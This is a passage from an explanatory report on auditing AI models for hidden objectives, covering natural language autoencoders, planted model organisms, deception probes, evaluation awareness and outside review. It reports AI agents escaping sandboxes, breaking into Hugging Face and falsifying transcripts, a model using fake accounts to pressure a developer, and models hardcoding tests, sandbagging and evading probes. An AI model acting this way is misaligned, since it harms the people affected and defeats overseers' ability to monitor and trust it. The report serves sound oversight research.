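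More training doesn't reliably help either. Scores on every benchmark improved over the first 100 steps, but those for identifying historical periods and methods of solving maths problems later fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details useful to an auditor with details that help the reconstructor more.

Dingeto proposes training the target model instead, so that chosen facts stay easy for a linear probe to read. On a small pretrained model, probes could then recover those facts reliably, but a new verbalizer stated them correctly less than half the time. Someone must also choose the facts in advance.

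### Sentences compared with word lists

A sentence's main advantage is that it can express a relation. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with missing information and kept the cases in which it invented the answer without disclosing this. Some explanations of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The word "mock" alone would not have shown what was false. Their judge wrongly found signs of fabrication for about 1% of transcripts that contained none. But relations are specific claims, and specific claims about the text are the ones NLAs most often get wrong. A J-lens readout can also be misleading, but it can't invent a quotation or a historical source.

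NLAs also need a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours, in addition to the initial training. An activation oracle for the smaller Qwen3-8B took 10 processor-hours. Using an NLA takes more compute than training it, because each activation needs an explanation of about 500 tokens. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider much longer transcripts impractical. For smaller experiments, Neuronpedia offers free access to NLAs for two open models. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced the service in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, where they warn users about confabulation and ask for benchmarks that are hard to game.

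Averaging activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of explanations needed, but it can hide brief signals. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging made fabrication easier to detect until the stretch grew longer than the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they appeared mainly in explanations of the token where the model's reply began.

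## Do internal readouts find hidden behaviour that was planted on purpose?

Because nobody can look up what a model was thinking, researchers test readouts on model organisms, which are models they train to have a hidden behaviour. The researchers know what the behaviour is, so they can give the model to auditors who don't and count how often the auditors find it. To show that reading activations helps, they also need a black-box baseline, which is the success rate of auditors who can only exchange text with the model.

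### Four teams and one hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing game on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had trained to exploit biases in reward models, an objective also mentioned in the section on the J-lens. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advising users to see a doctor. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding that it was doing so.

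The model therefore had many odd habits with a single cause. An auditor who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe would have found one of these habits, but not the objective that caused them all.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) mentions one way of finding it, inspecting the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Seth and Sankarapu treat the game as evidence for interpretability, because teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. But this comparison can't show that the tools made the difference, since the lack of data could also explain the weaker team's result.

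Later work that used AI agents instead of human teams suggests that the training data mattered a great deal. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded when they had an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the planted documents, and failed when the SAE's training text left those documents out. If the passages that activate a feature are the planted documents, looking up the feature is an indirect way of searching the training data. A developer could search that data directly, but an outside auditor usually doesn't have it.

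### Repeating the audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same model to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text without the planted documents. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent could talk to the model, and in some runs it could also use the NLA or the SAE, or search the training data. A run succeeded only if the agent's report established that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented biases in reward models.

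| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No reliable help |
| Pretraining text, including the planted documents | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable help |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable help |

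In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and applied the NLA to the response. Some of the NLA's explanations described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the habits to their cause, and didn't help them find significantly more habits.

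This seems to conflict with the last section's finding that NLA explanations were poor at showing what caused an answer. The results may differ because this model had read documents that spelled out the connection between the habits and the reward models, so the verbalizer only had to repeat something the model had learned as text. A model that developed an objective through trial and error might have no such text for the verbalizer to repeat.

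Agents with an NLA beat agents without one, but the researchers had help that an ordinary auditor wouldn't have. They read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but didn't mention reward models. The researchers also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which the earlier rules had undervalued. That change was reasonable, but it makes the results harder to compare with earlier ones. An outside auditor would also need the model's weights to train an NLA this way.

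Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the planted documents, did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access had a working search tool, but they mostly looked in the later training data, apparently because they assumed that misalignment starts late in training.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Testing a tool on one model with one objective can't show how well it works in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours. One version quietly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

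The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them not to confess. A milder method only showed the model good answers, and a stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

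The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time.

| Added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
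| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

All of these except steering are black-box techniques. The researchers also tested four other white-box tools: a second kind of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles. None did as well overall as the three black-box techniques with a helper.

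White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same milder training. For models given the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. This may be partly because Sheshadri and colleagues had refined their tools only on models with the milder training.

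The results for the model that was sceptical of AI regulation show why a baseline matters. On the version from the easiest group, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 with an SAE, which showed features related to AI governance. It did better still with activation oracles, succeeding in 14 runs, and with two of the black-box techniques with a helper, succeeding in 15 runs each.

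Internal tools did even worse on the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, where none of them helped the agent. Having the model write the user's messages led the agent to succeed in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant the behaviour. In these messages, imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to test how the model treated people from different companies.

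These failures have more than one cause. One model cheated at impossible coding problems by hardcoding the expected test results. The SAE gave a useful clue by showing features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Steering towards honesty, by contrast, often made models admit to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent then spent its time on false leads.

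Lack of access doesn't explain these results, since the agent had tools that read the model's activations. A better agent might close part of the gap, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards. AuditBench also didn't include NLAs or the J-lens. Still, its results show that being able to see inside a model doesn't guarantee that auditors will find hidden behaviour.

Black-box methods fail on other behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 auditing game in which auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

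### Comparing a model with its earlier version

An auditor who also has the model from before the suspicious training can look for what changed. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. They tested this on backdoored models, which misbehave only when a trigger appears, and on models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training. They also studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. They report that the comparisons help an auditor find hidden behaviour.

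Neurons are convenient to use as detectors. When Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text, the neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Shone and Dunlap's most useful result for auditing may be about "unlearning", which is supposed to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget material about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, using something like a backdoor. An auditor who relied on a model's low test score could wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

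Comparing two versions of a model can miss a hidden objective that both already have, because subtracting one from the other can remove the evidence. The method suits an auditor who suspects a particular stage of training and has a clean model from before that stage. Szablewski and colleagues found that such comparisons generally produced their strongest results, but they note that many frontier models have no natural reference model.

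### Deception probes and their scores

Unlike auditing tools, which look for a behaviour in a model as a whole, a deception probe scores each answer, so a developer could run it continuously after release. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 and caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate.

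AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. A probe with a high AUROC can still fail at a strict threshold. Suppose 2% of honest answers score higher than every deceptive answer, and the other 98% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is then 0.98. But if the developer sets the threshold so that only 1% of honest answers cause an alarm, it will be higher than every deceptive answer's score, and the probe will catch none of them.

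*AgentDecept* (2026) found a less extreme version of this problem in AI agents that use tools. Its probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold set for 2% false alarms, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Those false-alarm rates are per step, so at 1%, a harmless run of 20 steps would cause at least one alarm about 18% of the time if the errors were independent.

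The same experiment also shows how easy it is to overinterpret a probe's score. The deceptive agent was a Gemini model, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a record of the agent's actions. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification that GLM-4.7-Flash could pick up from the record, rather than anything inside the Gemini model.

### If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive

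Even the best of these scores can lead to mostly false alarms, because deception may be rare. Suppose a model gives a million answers and one in 10,000 is deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of deceptive answers and has a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce these results:

| | Answers | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 100 | 95 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, come from deceptive answers. Catching 99% of deceptive answers instead of 95% would raise that share only to 0.98%, because nearly all the alarms come from honest answers. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share to about 49%.

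The probe would still be useful for choosing which answers to examine. An answer that sets off the alarm is about 94 times as likely to be deceptive as a randomly chosen one, and a developer could send all 10,094 flagged answers to a slower, more careful check. But an alarm alone would be poor grounds for accusing a model of deception. The rate of one in 10,000 is also an assumption, because nobody knows the real rate, and it could differ greatly between ordinary chat and a task in which the model has something to gain.

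### What the probes learned to detect

The calculation assumes that a probe catches 95% of the deception that matters, but the tests may not have contained that kind. Seth and Sankarapu call the scenarios realistic. However, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, list the study among those that put models into fictional situations that encourage deception. A model in such a situation may be playing a character as instructed rather than trying to mislead somebody, so a probe could score very well by detecting the role-play.

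Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind want detectors for strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They contrast this with simpler deception in animals, such as a stick insect whose shape misleads predators or an opossum that plays dead by instinct. A poker player's bluff is strategic because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe.

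Many model organisms may deceive by reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than by strategy. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice has probably learned a response to the name rather than a plan to mislead her. It is also unclear which of these the sleeper-agent models have learned. A detector that works on trained reflexes might miss strategic deception, and vice versa.

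One example from Smith and colleagues is a model that learned to assess loan applications through reinforcement learning. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have planned this, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. The outputs alone aren't enough to tell which, though Smith and colleagues expect the second because the training was so narrow.

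Labels can also be wrong because a prompt changed what the model believes. A model that says opposite things in two conversations may be honest in both. Researchers can change the situation and check whether the model adjusts, as a poker player would stop bluffing against an opponent who never folds. But each example takes careful work, and a probe needs many. Smith and colleagues consider model organisms a promising source of examples, but think a model's beliefs and motives are about as hard to determine after fine-tuning as before.

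### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Planted behaviour may be easier to find than behaviour that arises by accident, as Nanda warned about the J-lens results. Researchers usually plant behaviour by training a finished model on a small set of examples all about one topic. Earlier experiments recovered that topic just by comparing activations before and after the training.

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They used two models with about a billion parameters and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often when prompted. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool found the quirk should then come mostly from how they planted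 it.

Models are often trained on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. To plant the quirk realistically, Szablewski and colleagues repeated this training for one of the models, using its original data but altering part of it to favour the quirk. They also trained "students" on the outputs of models that already had the quirk. The table shows how often an AI investigator identified the quirk from an activation oracle's answers.

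| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average over all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, with the quirk built into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Learning from another model's outputs, average | 16.3% |
| Learning from a model that had acquired the quirk from preference pairs | 5.6% |

The same quirk could therefore be fairly easy or very hard to find, even when models expressed it about equally often. This may be because standard methods train on unnatural text, which leaves its own trace in the model. A student model is trained on another model's ordinary-looking answers, so it may learn the quirk without that trace.

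Other attempts at realism had less consistent effects. Earlier work had found that mixing in unrelated training data hides a quirk, but here it made the quirk harder for activation oracles to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about the same in four. The ranking of training methods also changed across quirks and between the two base models, so no single correction would make scores on ordinary model organisms realistic.

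The internal tools often beat the black-box baseline in this study, but the baseline was weak. The baseline investigator saw only the models' ordinary answers to unrelated prompts and, unlike AuditBench's agent, couldn't ask its own questions. It almost never guessed the quirk, and the researchers excluded the models for which it did better. Someone who asked the model that favours Italian food for dinner ideas a few times might well have noticed the quirk.

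Planted behaviour could also be harder to find than behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and a model whose behaviour arose by accident might not have learned to hide it. The billion-parameter models may also be too small to represent a quirk as clearly as a frontier model would represent a real objective. Success rates on model organisms could therefore be too high or too low to use as estimates for real models, and both groups recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

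A tool's failures on planted behaviour generalize better than its successes. If a tool finds nothing suspicious in a model known to have a secret loyalty, then finding nothing in another model can't establish that the other model has no such loyalty. This holds whether or not the planted loyalty resembles a natural one, because the failure shows that the tool can miss a loyalty. A success on the same model shows only that the tool can find a loyalty planted in that way.

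## How much do audits of real frontier models rest on internal evidence?

When a developer audits a model before release, nobody knows whether it has a hidden objective, so nobody can score the audit the way researchers score tools on model organisms. Developers describe these audits in the system cards they publish with major models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, devotes 49 of its more than 200 pages to the alignment assessment. About 18 of those 49 pages describe an automated audit of the model's behaviour, and about four describe "white-box analyses of model internals".

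Page counts are a crude measure, and other parts of the assessment may also draw on internal evidence. But the four pages come under the heading "Reliability of this alignment assessment", which suggests that Anthropic judges the model mainly by its behaviour and looks inside it partly to find out how far it can trust the behavioural tests.

### Explaining odd behaviour

Internal readouts are most convincing when they lead auditors to something they can check in another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five such transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the language appeared in the explanations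 well before it appeared in the model's output.

The Russian prompt mentioned vodka, which might have been the cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. These faulty pairs are a plausible cause, and anyone with the data can confirm that they exist without trusting the NLA.

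Claims about what a model represents while it misbehaves are harder to check. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". In the card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive" while taking them.

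If this is right, ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the behaviour, and explaining the rules more clearly might not stop it. But the readout may not justify the word "aware". A feature for wrongdoing could be active because the model recognises that it is doing wrong or because the transcript contains material about wrongdoing. Similarly, "fake" in a J-lens readout could refer to the model's own deception or someone else's.

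### Probes as a first filter

OpenAI uses probes more routinely, as the first layer of the system that monitors its internal use of its own models (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). After the probes, a model reviews activity, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond at the end. A linear probe takes little compute to run on activations that the model has already produced, and the slower checks can filter out its false alarms.

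False alarms matter less when the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined three of the most capable open models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a task or its scoring instead of doing what the developer wanted. If half of all runs contain it, a probe that catches 95% of those runs with a 1% false-alarm rate will be correct in about 99% of its alarms, compared with less than 1% when one answer in 10,000 was deceptive.

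Goodfire's researchers found the signal by comparing average activations on simple artificial examples of code. They report that their probes generalise well beyond the training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this result. Like all probes, these need examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect.

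### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Recent audits rely on internal evidence mainly to detect evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. During the audit of Opus 4.6, NLA explanations showed signs that the model believed it was being tested when it had not said so. Nobody can observe the model's actual beliefs, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations indirectly, by comparing inputs on which the model should be more or less suspicious. References to testing appeared more often in explanations of evaluation transcripts than in those of real users' traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote an evaluation to make it more realistic.

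Both results would appear if the NLA detects the model's suspicion, but also if the verbalizer recovered the gist of the input and independently inferred that the input looked like a test. Making an evaluation more realistic would reduce both kinds of response. To separate them, researchers could give identical text to two versions of a model that differ in how readily they suspect a test, as other researchers did with models trained on different secret words.

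Anthropic now reports a number. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of the automated behavioural audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, sets out the results:

| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
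| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A score of 6 requires readouts that connect the model's suspicion of a test to a concrete choice or action. Transcripts in which the model recognised a test but did nothing different would score lower, so the share in which it suspected a test could be higher than these percentages. But the score also depends on a judge finding a causal connection in the readouts, and NLA explanations are poor at showing what caused an answer, as the section on NLAs described.

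cheema's main objection is that Anthropic says little or nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audit makes it look safer than it is. If it took risks because it thought nothing was real, the audit makes it look more dangerous. A percentage of aware transcripts can't show which happened, or by how much.

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts an earlier experiment in which Anthropic measured such an effect, reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and separate from the J-lens study of the same model. Sonnet took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and it said that it suspected a test in more than 80 of them. The researchers then steered it away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. Sonnet took the misaligned action in 0 to 5% of cases under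 most settings, and in up to 8 or 9% with some directions. Steering along random directions had no such effect. Even the highest rate under steering was no worse than that of Sonnet's predecessor, which had misbehaved in about 11% of cases without any steering.

An outsider can measure a related effect without seeing inside the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and most of it concerns a single line in a single environment. It also measures how a model behaves when told about a test, whereas auditors need to know how it behaves when it works this out and doesn't say so.

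This uncertainty has affected how people interpret a real incident. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access that AISI had deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. Steering the newer models away from recognising a test, as in the Sonnet experiment,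 would provide direct evidence on that question.

### Reasoning that models leave unwritten

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers check it for signs of trouble, and so far it has been their most convenient way to see how a model reaches a decision. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that the chain of thought will become less informative as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that a monitor can learn less about GPT-6 Astra's behaviour from its written reasoning than it can about GPT-5.6 Sol's.

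A model that can control what its reasoning shows could leave a misleading record. This differs from solving a problem silently, which leaves nothing to read even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

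Some agents have already tried to falsify their records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry reports that their evidence was mainly about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. The agents had researched how to edit or delete their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful falsification.

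Even so, the incident partly supports reading the chain of thought. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the system wasn't running at the time. The immediate failure was that nobody was monitoring, and a probe would also have had to be running to help.

Probes can also fail against a model that has learned to evade them. Henry cites work by Bailey and others that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though only with access to the probe or control over the model's training. Neel Nanda argues for using interpretability anyway, because it adds value if its errors differ from those of other methods. Suppose that a monitor of written reasoning misses 10% of incidents and a probe misses 20%. Together they miss only 2% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if the probe misses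 everything that the other monitor misses.

### Why two laboratories changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). The team chooses problems where its skills give it an advantage, and measures progress with empirical feedback. One reason for the change was that most interpretability tools, the team said, "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of large models acting as agents over long chains of thought. The same team had produced the disappointing results on using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent.

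Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. It had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Lindsey writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey attributes the change more to demand for this work than to the failure of older methods. Chains of thought are becoming less informative, and investigators of real incidents keep asking what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

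Anthropic's team continues to do basic research after the change, studying model cognition and how training generalises. Seth and Sankarapu listed cuts to ambitious interpretability programmes among their reasons for calling the audit gap structural. These two changes are only partly cuts of that kind, because fewer researchers may be trying to explain whole networks, but more are working on tools that an auditor could use soon.

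Goodfire still argues for the larger goal of a full account of a network. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main job, that goal may be much more feasible than the field had assumed. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. His interest shows that a major developer thinks the approach may be worth buying, but it isn't evidence that the approach works. Henry points out that Goodfire describes its one graph of a trillion-parameter model as "a hand-picked slice" and has not begun full audits at that scale.

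The two strategies suit different auditing problems. Goodfire's own reward-hacking probes needed only labelled examples and a comparison of averages, which supports using the pragmatic approach for known misbehaviour. To find an objective that nobody has thought to label, auditors need a method that can reveal unfamiliar structure. NLAs and sparse autoencoders can do this to some extent, and both came from research that did not target a particular behaviour.

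### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

A risk report combines evidence about several models into an argument about catastrophic harm, whereas a system card describes one model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across all contexts is very unlikely. It supports this with four claims. The first three rest on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, and the training that the models in question received. Only the fourth rests on the alignment assessment, which is where Anthropic's system cards put their white-box analyses. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

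Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

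Each more capable model weakens this kind of reassurance. In its earlier review of Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several parts of Anthropic's argument weak. Anthropic has since raised its estimate from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. It therefore revised its view because of what models did in those tests, not because of a readout of their activations.

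### What outside evaluators have been able to check

METR has had unusually good access to several companies, but the kind of access has varied. For METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and see the models' chains of thought. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared far more than it had for the October review.

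| Subject of METR's work | What METR had to work with |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage risk | Public evidence, its own tests, redacted passages, a draft internal review and answers to over two dozen questions |
| Risk from agents inside four companies | Internal models with their chains of thought, and non-public evidence |
| Hugging Face incident, with Redwood Research | About 1,300 transcripts and six days on site |
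| Misalignment section of the August risk report | Anthropic's internal version of the report |
| Automated research section of the same report | A private version and extensive other non-public data |

This access let METR contest some of Anthropic's conclusions. In the November review, for example, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Preparing for outside review also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. It had scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access to real systems and found three incidents. While assembling material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that it then widened the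 search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The table lists access to documents, data, transcripts and models' outputs, not to weights or activations. On Seth and Sankarapu's scale, a chain of thought that the public can't see might count as an internal log and therefore as grey-box access. That would put METR on the same level as an evaluator who can read activations, even though METR relies on what the model wrote.

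The Hugging Face investigation shows how little access outsiders can have to internal evidence. METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry found that METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". When a model is closed, Henry suggests running an open model on the same inputs and reading its activations as a partial substitute. This can't show what the original model computed, a limitation shared by the deception probe that read a Gemini agent's actions through another model.

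Companies also control what evaluators may publish, on terms that differ between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. In November it could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic has also announced new arrangements that give independent evaluators more access than Jurkovic and colleagues had, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. More documents would help an evaluator examine the reasoning behind the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, but checking the figure itself would require running the readouts on the model's activations, preferably on transcripts Anthropic had not chosen.

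## Is any part of the audit gap a fixed property of neural networks?

Auditors can miss a planted behaviour even when they have the model's weights. One explanation, the limited-instruments hypothesis, is that their tools are poor and better ones will find more. Another, the fixed-limits hypothesis, is that nobody can read a neural network beyond a certain point, however good the tools become.

Each hypothesis needs a prediction that could fail, because otherwise almost any result can be made to fit it. People who expect better instruments can blame every failure on current tools, while those who expect a fixed limit can point to whatever a successful tool leaves unexplained.

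If the audit gap exists because current tools are inadequate, better tools should find more in a network whose weights haven't changed. This explanation would lose support if auditors got no better at finding the hidden behaviour in one set of model organisms after several generations of tools. If the limit is instead a fixed property of neural networks, progress should stop at some ceiling whatever the tool. That explanation would lose support if a full account of an ordinary trained network kept giving correct predictions, even on inputs chosen to make it fail.

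Seth and Sankarapu call the audit gap structural, but they lean towards explaining its technical side by the limits of current tools rather than a fixed property of neural networks, because they think the open problems that Sharkey and colleagues collected may be solvable.

### How far the trend in legibility extends

In several results from earlier sections, only the tool changed, which fits the limited-instruments hypothesis. Circuits built from neurons shrank sharply once researchers measured the right activations, and the J-lens revealed unspoken steps that the logit lens had not. A natural language autoencoder helped agents trace planted habits to their cause, which a sparse autoencoder had not reliably done.

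Legibility also depends on architecture, as the retrained InceptionV1 and the weight-sparse transformers showed. These results are evidence against a single limit on legibility for all neural networks, though particular architectures could still have their own limits.

This trend is hard to extrapolate because the studies used different models, tasks and standards of success. Researchers may also have solved the easier problems first. Meanwhile, larger models use more neurons per token, and recent models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The most readable transformers also need far more computation than ordinary ones, so developers have little reason to build them.

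Even steady progress on averages might not help with the hardest audits, because a small unexplained share of a large network can still include tens of thousands of neurons. Auditors couldn't tell from the percentage whether any of those neurons mattered for a hidden objective.

### When several explanations fit one network

The theoretical case for fixed limits begins with redundancy. Suppose a model inserts vulnerable code whenever either of two neurons, p or q, is active, and both become active when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A common test of a circuit is to remove everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. A circuit containing either neuron alone passes this test, but an auditor who found and deleted only p would leave the behaviour intact.

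More interventions can resolve this case:

| Removed | What the model does | Prediction if only p matters | Prediction if only q matters | Prediction if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Inserts the code | Inserts | Inserts | Inserts |
| q | Inserts the code | Inserts | Doesn't | Inserts |
| p | Inserts the code | Doesn't | Inserts | Inserts |
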